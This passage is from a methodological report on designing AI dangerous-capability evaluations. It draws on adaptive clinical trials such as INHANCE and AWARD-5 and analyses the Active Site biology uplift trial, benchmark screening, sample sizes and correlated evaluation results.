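The first stage would therefore have 41% of the patients. The planners chose these numbers by simulating each scenario 100,000 times. With 115 patients per arm, the trial would keep two appropriate doses at least 75% of the time. The second stage would have 90% power to show that a dose beat the placebo and at least 85% power to show that it was not much worse than tiotropium. The planners would divide alpha by four in the final test to allow for the choice of doses, even though they would test only two doses.

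The actual numbers were close to the plan. Barnes, Pocock and colleagues (2010), in *Integrating indacaterol dose selection in a clinical study in COPD*, report on 801 patients in the first stage. *An Overview of Adaptive Designs* lists 1,683 patients in the four arms that continued. That is about 420 per arm, so the total probably includes first-stage patients.

An independent committee selected the doses after two weeks of treatment, using thresholds for two measures of how much air patients could breathe out in one second. To pass, a dose had to improve on the placebo by 140 ml at the end of the 24 hours between doses, and by 220 ml on average between one and four hours after a dose. The committee would keep the lowest dose that passed both thresholds and the next higher dose. *Using a DMC for dose selection in a phase IIb/III adaptive design* (Lawrence, 2016) lists further rules for when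 no dose passed both.

On the 24-hour measure, the improvements were 150 ml for the 75 µg dose, 180 ml for 150 µg, 210 ml for 300 µg and 200 ml for 600 µg. All four doses passed that threshold, but 150 µg was the lowest to pass both thresholds, so the committee kept 150 and 300 µg. Lawrence reports that after 12 weeks both of these doses outperformed the placebo by 180 ml, compared with 140 ml for tiotropium.

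The first stage was large enough to show that every dose worked, but not to rank the doses reliably. Friede and colleagues infer from the published confidence intervals that the estimated improvement for each dose had a standard error of about 30 ml, as large as the difference in improvement between the 75 and 150 µg doses. Halving the standard error would have taken four times as many patients.

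The choice of doses therefore depended heavily on the exact rule. The 2007 plan had only the 24-hour threshold, and applying it to these results would have kept 75 and 150 µg instead. The committee followed its rule correctly but dropped the 75 µg dose. The FDA approved indacaterol at that dose in 2011, according to *Limitations of model based dose selection for indacaterol* (2012).

### AWARD-5: following the early results

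Eli Lilly's AWARD-5 trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide began by comparing seven doses with a placebo and the existing drug sitagliptin. *Dose-finding results in an adaptive, seamless, randomized trial of once-weekly dulaglutide* (Skrivanek, Gaydos and colleagues, 2014) reports that the trial assigned three patients to dulaglutide for every one on sitagliptin and one on placebo. The number of patients on each dose depended on the results so far, which is called response-adaptive allocation.

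The proportions were fixed for the first 50 patients, according to *Revisiting a Seamless 2/3 Trial* (2025) by Berry Consultants, a firm that helped design the trial. If those patients followed the overall ratio and were spread evenly over the doses, each dose had only about four. After the first 50, an algorithm updated the proportions every two weeks. It scored each dose on blood sugar, weight, heart rate and blood pressure, and assigned more new patients to doses with better scores. According to *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, some weaker-looking doses still had a chance of receiving patients, in case one of them was effective.

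The algorithm predicted later results from earlier ones, so it could choose the 1.5 mg and 0.75 mg doses as soon as its rules allowed, before any patient had reached the 12-month visit. The Hospitalist's *Novel GLP-1 agonist dulaglutide wins AWARD for type 2 diabetes* reports that both doses controlled blood sugar better than sitagliptin in the 52-week comparison, which had 1,098 patients.

*Application of adaptive design methodology* reports that the design found the correct doses 88% of the time in simulations. Berry Consultants says that adaptive allocation let the trial explore seven doses instead of three with few or no extra patients, and that the trial might otherwise have missed the dose Lilly eventually sold. The firm has an interest in this conclusion, and nobody ran the three-dose trial for comparison. To prepare, the team simulated more than 500 versions of the design and checked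 the type I error rate in over 300 scenarios where the drug had no benefit.

### Objections to response-adaptive allocation

The two main aims of response-adaptive allocation are to give more patients the better treatment and to increase power. The best proportions depend on the aim. Zhu and colleagues describe a rule that keeps power fixed while minimising the number of patients whose treatment fails. It assigns patients in proportion to the square roots of the success rates, so treatments that work 36% and 64% of the time would get 43% and 57% of the patients.

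One objection is that conditions can change during a trial. Suppose a useless drug and a placebo each get 50 of the first 100 patients, and 40% of patients recover in both groups. The drug happens to look promising, so it gets 80 of the next 100. These patients are less ill, and 60% recover in both groups. Overall, 68 of 130 patients on the drug recover (52%), compared with 32 of 70 on the placebo (46%), because a larger share of the drug's patients joined when recovery was more likely. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing only patients who joined in the same period.

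Uneven groups can also reduce power. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, an 80:20 split needs 56% more patients than an even split for the same precision. An effective treatment with unlucky early results may also get so few patients that it never recovers. The method works only if results arrive quickly compared with recruitment, which is why Lilly restricted how fast AWARD-5 could recruit.

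Some of these problems are smaller in AI evaluations. Results often arrive within hours, and evaluators can run tasks in random order and keep the model fixed. Better tools or prompts introduced partway through could still distort a comparison. The ethical argument for adaptive allocation does not apply, because a failed attempt by a model harms nobody.

Adaptive allocation could still find dangerous behaviour sooner. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) directed later tests of AI models towards weaknesses that earlier tests had exposed. This found more failures than a fixed set of prompts did, but the method does not estimate how often failures occur in use.

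When the goal is to clear a model, adaptive allocation has the same drawback as dropping an elicitation method. A method that can elicit a dangerous capability may fail its first few tasks by chance and then be assigned very few others. Evaluators should therefore set a minimum number of tasks for each method, large enough to rule out a dangerous success rate.

### The size of a shared control arm

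When several doses share one control arm, the control patients contribute to every comparison, so the control arm should be larger than the others. Suppose each of *k* doses has *n* patients, the control arm has *m* patients, and outcomes have variance σ² in every group. The estimated difference in mean outcome between a dose and the control then has variance σ²(1/*n* + 1/*m*).

Adding one patient to each of the *k* doses reduces this variance by about σ²/*n*², or σ²/(*kn*²) per added patient. Adding one control patient reduces it by about σ²/*m*². At the best split, these reductions per patient are equal, so *m* = *n*√*k*. With four doses, the control arm should have twice as many patients as each dose.

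AWARD-5 came close to this rule, under which the placebo group would be √7, or about 2.6, times as large as each dose group. Its placebo group was planned to be 7/3, or about 2.3, times as large as the average dose group. INHANCE was designed with equal groups, perhaps because it had several aims besides comparing each dose with the placebo.

The rule applies directly to uplift trials. If 120 people take part in a trial of four AI models, evaluators should put 40 in the group without AI and 20 in each model's group. This gives 10% less variance in each comparison than five groups of 24. The rule does not apply when evaluators compare elicitation methods with a fixed threshold, because there is no control arm.

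### When samples differ in cost

Patients in different arms of a drug trial usually cost about the same, but AI tests can differ in cost by orders of magnitude. A benchmark item may take a few seconds of computing, an agent task may take hours, and a participant in an uplift trial may need weeks of supervision.

The reasoning behind the control-arm rule also gives a rule for this case. Suppose evaluators add up the results of several tests, where test *i* has *n*ᵢ samples, a standard deviation of σᵢ and a cost of *c*ᵢ per sample. One more sample of test *i* reduces the total variance by about σᵢ²/*n*ᵢ². Each test should give the same reduction per dollar, because otherwise the evaluators could gain by moving money from one test to another. This means that σᵢ²/(*n*ᵢ²*c*ᵢ) must be equal for all tests, so

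*n*ᵢ is proportional to σᵢ/√*c*ᵢ.

If one test costs 100 times as much per sample as another and their results vary equally, it should get a tenth as many samples and ten times the budget. If some tests count for more in the overall result, evaluators multiply each test's sample size by its weight.

The table shows an invented budget of $61,000. The success rate is 20% in every test, so the standard deviation of a single result is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4.

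| Sample | Cost of one | Number | Total cost | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark item | $1 | 1,000 | $1,000 | 1.3 |
| Agent task | $100 | 100 | $10,000 | 4.0 |
| Human participant | $2,500 | 20 | $50,000 | 8.9 |

With the same budget, the variance of the total would be about 2.1 times as large under either of two simpler policies: buying about 23 samples of each kind, or spending a third of the money on each test.

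The rule depends on each test measuring part of what the evaluators want to know. It would make sense, for example, if they were averaging a model's performance over three parts of an attack that each needed a different kind of test. It fails when the cheap test is only a stand-in for the expensive one.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often novices would succeed at a laboratory task with a model's help, and that even a perfectly measured benchmark score would predict this rate with a typical error of 15 percentage points. The overall error would be 15.05 points with 1,000 benchmark items and 15.01 with 10,000. Seven participants alone would give a standard error of about 15 points, making them about as informative as an unlimited number of benchmark items. Evaluators should then run only enough items to decide whether the human trial is worth doing, and spend the rest of the money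 on participants.

### How prior beliefs change the best design

The best design also depends on how likely the model is to be safe. For example, one version of the 30-task test with a halfway look allows two successes and stops early only for danger, while the other allows one success and can also clear the model early.

| | Two successes allowed | One success allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Average tasks, safe model (5% success rate) | 29.5 | 20.5 |
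| Average tasks, model at the threshold (20%) | 21.0 | 17.0 |
| Chance of clearing the safe model | 81% | 63% |
| Chance of clearing the model at the threshold | 4.4% | 4.0% |

The stricter design, which allows one success, saves tasks but clears fewer safe models, so evaluators need to decide how many tasks a missed clearance is worth. Suppose failing to clear a safe model is as bad as running 100 extra tasks. For a safe model, the stricter design then saves 9 tasks, but its additional missed clearances are as bad as running 18 extra tasks. For a dangerous model, it saves 4 tasks and has no such loss. The stricter design is therefore better if the probability that the model is safe is below 31%, and the more lenient one is better above that.

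This calculation leaves out the small difference in false clearances, which can matter more than the amount of testing. If a false clearance is 100 times as bad as failing to clear a safe model, it is as bad as having to run 10,000 tasks. Reducing its probability by 0.4 percentage points is then worth about 44 tasks whenever the model is dangerous, and the stricter design is better unless the model is at least 84% likely to be safe.

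A developer could reasonably use the lenient design for a small model that scores well below one it has already cleared, and the strict design for a new frontier model. It should choose the design before seeing any results.

### When a model is close to the threshold

The October 2026 survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* reviews 119 papers on ways to get the result of a full AI benchmark from fewer tests. Some methods choose a subset of items in advance. For several widely used benchmarks, fewer than 20% of items can give results close to those of the full set. Adaptive methods instead use each result to choose the next item or decide when to stop.

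Adaptive stopping saves the most tests when the answer is clear, while closely matched models may need almost the full benchmark. Fixed-budget methods keep the total number of tests the same but move tests from weak candidates to strong ones. This helps developers find the best model but gives little information about the others. If the available items cannot distinguish two models, the survey recommends leaving the comparison unresolved.

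Most of this evidence concerns differences between models, but the same arithmetic applies to a capability threshold. The number of tasks needed rises roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the model's success rate and the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20%, and evaluators want at most a 5% chance of false clearance and an 80% chance of clearing the model. They need about 30 tasks if its true success rate is 5%, 80 if it is 10%, 370 if it is 15% and 2,400 if it is 18%. With a set of 400 tasks, adaptive testing could therefore save a lot of effort on the weakest of these models but very little on the one at 15%, and it could rarely clear the one at 18%.

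New frontier models may also be the hardest to test with a reduced set of items. Many methods choose items based on how earlier models answered them, but more capable models may show different patterns, according to the survey. After a large jump in performance, a random sample can work about as well as these methods. If evaluators choose some items more often than others, they have to correct the score, for example by giving half as much weight to items that were twice as likely to be chosen.

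An evaluation with fewer tests can still be slower or more expensive. The survey counts the cost of building and updating the method as well as running it, and recommends reporting computing, human review and elapsed time separately. Adaptive tests have to wait for earlier results, while a full benchmark can run in parallel, so a developer in a hurry may do better to run every item if the items are cheap. At $100 per agent task, the 2,400 tasks needed for a model at 18% would cost $240,000, and it may be more sensible to apply the stronger safeguards without settling the question.

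## When the screening test and the final test measure different things

INHANCE's committee chose doses after two weeks of treatment, but the trial compared them with the placebo at 12 weeks. Many seamless trials choose arms on an early endpoint and test the chosen arm on a later one, because waiting for every patient's final outcome would bring back the gap between phases. AI evaluators do much the same when they use a benchmark of a model's knowledge to decide whether it needs an uplift trial, although the trial measures what people can do with the model's help.

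### Choosing an arm on early results

Kunz, Friede and colleagues (2014), in *Data-driven treatment selection for seamless phase II/III trials incorporating early-outcome data*, compared two rules for making the choice. Suppose 100 patients in each group have reached the early endpoint by the interim analysis, but only 40 of them have reached the final one. A rule that Friede and colleagues published in 2011 keeps the arm with the best early results and ignores the final ones. Stallard's rule, from 2010, uses both. It takes the final results of the 40 and corrects them if those patients were unusually lucky or unlucky at the early endpoint:

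corrected final effect = *F*₄₀ − *b*(*E*₄₀ − *E*₁₀₀)

*F*₄₀ is the final effect among the 40 patients, and *E*₄₀ and *E*₁₀₀ are the early effects among the 40 and among all 100. The slope *b* is how much better a patient's final result tends to be for each extra point at the early endpoint.

*Flexible selection of a single treatment incorporating short-term endpoint information* (Stallard, Kunz and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the second rule with simulated data for the Alzheimer's drug galantamine. The final endpoint is the change in score on a test of mental ability after six months, and the early endpoint is the change after three. The slope is about 0.77. The table shows each dose's advantage over the placebo, in points.

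| Dose | Three months, first 40 patients | Three months, all 100 | Six months, first 40 | Six months, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 mg | 0.61 | 1.09 | 2.15 | 2.53 |
| 24 mg | 2.20 | 2.30 | 3.88 | 3.96 |
| 32 mg | 2.64 | 1.23 | 4.86 | 3.77 |

Both rules choose 24 mg, although 32 mg looks best on the six-month results alone. This is because the first 40 patients on 32 mg did much better at three months than the other 60, so the correction lowers that dose's effect to 4.86 − 0.77 × (2.64 − 1.23), or 3.77.

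### What a weak link costs

Stallard's rule works well if patients who do well on the early endpoint also tend to do well on the final one. Friede's rule mostly depends on treatments with large early effects also having large final effects, which may not be the case even when individual patients' early and final results are strongly linked.

Kunz and colleagues give an example from a trial of a blood pressure drug. After four weeks, one regimen had lowered blood pressure by 3.4 mmHg more than the placebo, nearly as much as the best regimen's 3.8. After eight weeks, its advantage had shrunk to 0.6, the smallest of the four regimens, while the best regimen's was 3.9. Kunz and colleagues calculated how often each rule would choose these regimens if each group had four-week results for 45 patients and eight-week results for ten of them. Friede's rule would choose the best regimen 47% of the time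 and the weakest 34% of the time, compared with 72% and 7% for Stallard's rule.

A wrong choice reduces power because the trial tests an inferior drug in its second stage. It does not increase false positives if the final test uses only the final endpoint and adjusts for the choice. With a combination test, researchers can ensure this by counting each patient in the stage in which they joined, even if the final result arrives much later, as in survival trials. The false positive rate then stays below its limit whichever rule they use to choose the drug. *An adaptive seamless phase II/III design for oncology trials* (2011) presents a method of this kind for cancer trials in which the two phases measure different but correlated outcomes.

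Designs that pool the data and raise the critical value need more care. In Stallard's three-dose example, the critical value of 2.19 assumes that the researchers have seen final results from a fifth of the patients, such as 40 of an eventual 200 per group. If they have also seen early results from another 60, those results partly predict the same patients' final results, which will count in the final test. The researchers can therefore choose a dose whose results owe more to chance than the critical value allows for.

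Stallard and colleagues found that this can raise a 2.5% error rate to as much as 2.98% when the endpoints have a correlation of 0.9. Using a critical value of 2.27 brings the error rate back down. This correction is slightly too small in very small trials, but otherwise it gives a little more power than a combination test.

Information from outside the trial causes no such inflation, because it is unrelated to chance variation in the trial patients' outcomes. Evaluators can likewise use benchmark scores however they like to choose models for an uplift trial. But they would need a correction if they dropped a model midway because its users were slow to finish the first laboratory task, and then tested another model using participants whose early progress they had already seen.

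The points above concern false alarms. A benchmark weakly linked to uplift is a more serious problem when evaluators presume danger, because a dangerous model with a low score never reaches the trial and is falsely cleared. The weak link also still causes wasted trials.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, tested how well benchmark scores carry over to the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, which had 153 novices and ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of the novices to use the internet and the latest AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training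 in using AI before being assigned to a group.

The tasks were a harmless imitation of the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The main outcome was whether a participant finished all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their samples did not.

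Four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Some results suggested that the models had helped. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group (one-sided p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

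Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence they estimated 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). This estimate is above 1 even though the AI group did slightly worse on it, because the model treats the effects on different tasks as related, so the tasks where AI seemed to help raise the estimate. The estimate is a reasonable summary, but weaker evidence than a planned comparison would have been.

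The result surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median predictions were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The virologists among the 77 were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

One explanation is that laboratory work needs hands-on skill that a chatbot cannot teach, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Another is that the models gave a lot of bad advice, as *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right DNA fragments for the assembly task. Many of them had also requested wrong ones, and their notebooks show that only 29 used both the right fragments and the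 right method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded, so a lack of hands-on skill may have been less of an obstacle than it first seemed. Choosing the fragments is purely computational, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

### Larger gains at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also tested novices with models from mid-2025, including some of the same ones, but on eight sets of computer-based problems. Novices had up to 13 hours for some problems. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) were 4.16 times as high with AI, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts without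 AI scored 22%.

| | Active Site trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Assignment | Random, one group each | Ten people alternated between conditions. The other 47 had one condition each. |
| Outcome | Finished laboratory work | Answers to set problems |
| Without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
| With AI | 5.2% | Over 17% |

This study was smaller and less tightly controlled than the trial, and the repeated measurements on ten participants complicate its analysis. But these weaknesses are unlikely to explain such a large difference between the results. The outcome in the computer-based study was a correct answer, but people in the laboratory also had to recognise the answer as correct and carry it out.

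The exception among the eight problem sets was a long virology problem, on which novices with AI scored 53% and those without it 58%. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that described the method, which may have left the models little to add. They also mention a missing instruction and some refusals by the models, which complicate the comparison.

### What a benchmark can screen out

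A high score therefore does not show that a model gives dangerous uplift. According to a post by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But similar models later made no clear difference to whether novices finished the laboratory tasks.

A low score is reassuring only if two conditions hold:

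- **The harm requires the skill that the benchmark tests.** In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If so, a model could fail a test of advanced virology and still help someone who takes an easier route.
- **Attackers have no other source of the skill.** More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without AI. A model that knew nothing about cell culture could still be dangerous if it helped those people with the next step.

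If either condition fails, adding questions to the benchmark does not help. The 30-task test limits false clearance to 4.4% only for models whose danger shows up as success at tasks of that kind. Suppose 30% of dangerous models help attackers in some way the tasks do not cover, and succeed at only 5% of the tasks. The test would clear 81% of these models, so it would falsely clear at least 24% of all dangerous models.

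Evaluators can make a screening test more realistic. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* presents a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which models must interpret raw experimental data. These tasks are closer than exam questions to what a novice at a laboratory bench needs help with, though no person has to act on the model's answers.

To find out whether any benchmark predicts uplift, evaluators would need to compare scores and trial results across several models. Friede's rule likewise relies on the link between the early and final effects of whole treatments. The Active Site trial cannot provide this comparison because participants could switch freely between models, so it measured the models' combined effect. Within the AI group, people who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, but this does not show whether models with higher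 benchmark scores give more uplift.

### What the trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. With about 75 people per group, the trial would then have had 90% power at a one-sided alpha of 5%. Far fewer people finished, and the researchers later calculated that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. With a 6.6% success rate in the internet group, an odds ratio of 2 means a 12.4% success rate in the AI group. Detecting that difference with 90% power would take about 440 people per group.

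Whether the trial was too small depends on the capability threshold evaluators choose. The observed difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −10 to +7. These results rule out an increase of 15 points for novices working under the trial's conditions, but not a doubling of the success rate, because the interval for the risk ratio reaches 2.62. A threshold based on ratios makes some sense for biological weapons, because doubling a small success rate doubles the number of people who could succeed, but testing it takes many more participants.

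A trial like this one also doesn't test the worst case. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the greatest risk from frontier models, since people may become better at using the models and developers may build tools on top of them. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of the participants' experiments.

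### Re-estimating the sample size

Researchers can protect a trial against wrong guesses about success rates by recalculating its sample size partway through. In a blinded re-estimation, they see only the pooled results of all participants, while in an unblinded one they also see how the groups differ.

Here, the blinded version would have shown from the overall completion rate alone that the expected difference of 21.6 points was absent. The plan implied that 29.6% of all participants would finish the core tasks, but only 9 of 153 (5.9%) did. Two equal groups with an overall rate of 5.9% can differ by at most 11.8 points. If the researchers had kept the odds ratio of 2.9 implied by their plan and adjusted only the overall rate, they would have found that they needed about 310 people per group.

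Blinded re-estimation has little effect on the type I error rate, because the overall rate does not show which group is ahead. Unblinded re-estimation can respond to a promising but uncertain effect, but with a higher risk of error. Adding participants because the early results look good, then using an ordinary final test, can raise a 5% error rate to as much as 11.5%. A combination test with weights fixed in advance prevents this increase. The same applies to a clearance test, where a developer might be tempted to keep adding participants after its model almost passes.

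The Active Site researchers could not have used either method to change the number of participants. They randomised everyone in a single batch before the laboratory work began, so by the time the low success rate was visible, all 153 people were well into the eight weeks. An interim look could still have helped in other ways:

- **More time.** The researchers could have extended the trial for both groups. This would have helped people who were progressing slowly, but not those who had given up.
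- **A more common outcome.** They could have made progress through the steps the main outcome while still blinded. That would have increased power, but progress is only a stand-in for finishing, so the trial would have had the same weakness as a benchmark to a lesser degree.
- **A second batch.** They could have recruited more people using the success rate from the first batch. This would have meant running the laboratory for another eight weeks or more.

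They did make smaller changes without knowing how the groups compared. On the second day, they lowered the accuracy participants needed to move on from the pipetting exercise. After the trial but before unblinding, they reduced the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original, because participants had received too little material to make more.

Recruiting in two batches from the start would have been the better design. At the actual rate, a first batch of 76 would have produced four or five successes instead of the expected 22 or so, and the researchers could have revised the plan before recruiting anyone else. Recruiting in batches takes longer, though, and delay matters more for AI models than for most drugs.

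### Models that change during the trial

A drug stays the same while researchers test it, but four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial, according to the METR post. The AI group received GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. These additions did not bias the comparison, because both groups worked over the same period, but they changed what the trial measured. It measured the effect of access to whatever the three companies offered that summer, not the effect of any single model. Keeping the models fixed would have made the result clearer, but it would have applied to products that were already out of date.

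After the last session, Hong and colleagues took almost six more months to release their results, on February 18, 2026. A developer that has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it cannot wait that long.

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, proposes in the METR post to stop trying to fit such trials into release schedules. Developers would keep running benchmarks on each new model, while a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, checked whether the benchmarks were still informative. If evidence were needed constantly, researchers could run a "continuous" trial, recruiting new participants as new models came out.

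Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a developer can largely reverse. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than its benchmark scores suggested, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose weights people have already downloaded. The proposal also fails if a few months of extra risk would be intolerable. And if every trial took as long to publish as the first, the newest public results would always describe models six months to a year old.

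He argues that finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a leading benchmark, cost $0.4 million, and gives a figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but models now often beat experts on a new benchmark within months, after which it can no longer rule out danger.

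The comparison is less favourable for a trial large enough to detect a doubling. The Active Site trial cost about $12,400 per participant, so a trial with 880 participants would cost nearly $11 million at the same rate. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed, so the true figure would be lower, but a larger trial would still need more laboratory space and supervision.

A repeat of the same size might also fail to detect a difference. After learning the 2025 results, forecasters in the study by Parry and colleagues gave a median prediction that 7% of the AI group would finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. If the internet group's rate were 5%, detecting the difference between the groups with 90% power would take about 2,400 people per group. But the transcripts that Rodriguez and colleagues analysed are a reason to expect more from newer models, and a jump to 25% would be easy to detect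 with the original group sizes.

### Platform trials and old control groups

Medicine already has a version of the continuous trial, called a platform trial, in which researchers keep one protocol and one control arm running while they add and drop treatments. Britain's RECOVERY trial did this with COVID-19 treatments during the pandemic. For AI, each new model could become an arm, and evaluators would not have to design the tasks, obtain ethical approval and equip a laboratory every time. Participants would use only the model assigned to them, so the trial would also provide the separate results for each model that are needed to check a benchmark.

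Some of the control participants, called non-concurrent controls, will have finished before a new model joins. Suppose a platform trial recruits 75 people to its internet group in each half of the year, and a new model joins in July with 75 people of its own. Including the earlier controls would reduce the variance of the comparison by 25%. But, as with response-adaptive allocation, conditions may have changed since then, perhaps because online videos have improved or because the new recruits have less aptitude for laboratory work.

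| Internet group, January to June | Internet group, July to December | New model's group | True uplift | Apparent uplift with all controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 16% | 0 points | 3 points |
| 16% | 10% | 16% | 6 points | 3 points |

In the first row, the old controls make a useless model look helpful. In the second, they hide half of a real effect, which could lead evaluators to clear the model wrongly. Statisticians can adjust for the period in which people joined, but the usual adjustment works only if conditions changed by the same amount for every group. That is doubtful here, because better online videos might help people without AI more than people who already have a good model to ask. Evaluators who want to clear a model should therefore compare it only with people who joined at the same time, and accept the larger sample this requires.

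## Evaluation samples that are not independent

The error rates calculated so far for the 30-task test are valid only if the task results are independent, but results are often correlated. A model that solves one version of a hacking problem will probably solve the next version too, so the second result adds little information. Evaluators who treat the two results as independent will overestimate the precision of their test and may clear dangerous models several times as often as they intended.

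### Where dependence comes from

Results can depend on each other for at least six reasons:

- Evaluators run the same task several times, and the attempts differ only because the model's output is partly random.
- Several tasks come from one template, software project or scenario.
- One grader, human or AI, marks every answer, so a lenient grader raises every score.
- People in an uplift trial do several tasks each, as ten did in the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, and able people do better at all of them.
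- Evaluators test several checkpoints, or saved versions, of one model, and these share most of its strengths and weaknesses.
- The second stage of an evaluation repeats items from the first.

Three nearly identical checkpoints that pass the same 30 tasks are barely more reassuring than one. But shared items help when evaluators only want to know which of two models is better, because a hard item lowers both scores and its effect cancels out when they are subtracted. If the two models' item scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, using the same items instead of separate ones halves the variance of the difference. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, therefore corrected for shared prompts when comparing prompts but not when comparing models, where the correction would have gone in the wrong direction.

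### The design effect

Suppose each result has variance σ², and results come in groups of *m*. Any two results from the same group have correlation ρ, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation, and results from different groups are independent. The sum of one group's results has variance *m*σ² from the individual results, plus *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. With *n* results in total, the variance of their average is therefore

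(σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing *n* by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent results that would give an equally precise estimate.

Suppose evaluators run 200 items ten times each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 2,000 attempts give about as much information as 364 independent ones. If the evaluators treat all 2,000 as independent, their z-score has a standard deviation of √5.5, or 2.35, instead of 1. The usual one-sided 5% threshold of 1.645 is then only 0.70 standard deviations above the mean, so the test rejects a true null hypothesis about 24% of the time.

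### What repeated attempts can buy

More attempts at the same items soon stop helping.

| Attempts at each of 200 items | Total attempts | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 267 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 333 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 364 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 396 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of items divided by ρ, which is 400 here. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this limit in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* by running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, under two prompts. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed all five times or failed all five. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% for the model whose answers varied most. The models ran at a low temperature, which makes output less random, so repetition may help more at higher temperatures.

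Repetition can still be the better purchase if new items are expensive. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of attempts per item that gives the most precision for the money, which can be written as

√[(1 − ρ)/ρ × (cost of a new item)/(cost of an attempt)].

If ρ is 0.5 and writing an item costs as much as 100 attempts, the best number of attempts per item is ten. That cost ratio might be realistic for a hacking task that takes an expert several days to build.

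The correction also depends on what the evaluators want to know. The calculation so far treats the items as a sample from all the tasks that matter. If evaluators care only about the model's average on these 200 items, the choice of items adds no uncertainty. The variance of the average is then (1 − ρ)σ²/*n*, so with ρ at 0.5 the 2,000 attempts give the same precision as 4,000 independent ones. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, an interval that treated all the runs as independent was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems, and about twice as wide for the same problems.

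A capability threshold concerns what a model could do in the world, so evaluators generally need the interval for new items. The narrower interval is enough to check whether a model would again exceed a set score, such as one of OpenAI's indicative thresholds, on a fixed test.

### When every result shares a grader

A shared grader puts all the results in one group, so even a tiny correlation matters. Suppose a model succeeds at 20% of tasks, and differences in leniency among possible graders typically move its score by 4 percentage points. This corresponds to a ρ of about 0.01. With one grader, 2,000 attempts then provide as much information as about 95 independent attempts, and adding more could never raise that figure above 100.

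*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the number of results from a single group needed to match *n*₀ independent ones as *n*₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − *n*₀ρ). When ρ is 0.01, it takes 99 results to match 50 independent ones and 891 to match 90, and no number of results from the group can match 100.

Having the same AI grader rate an answer repeatedly adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten repeated ratings of an item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), adding items and repetitions averages out the noise from each, but averaging out the effect of the scoring method requires using several methods. Evaluators could divide the answers among several graders, or have experts check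 a sample to estimate the grader's bias.

### Measured correlations

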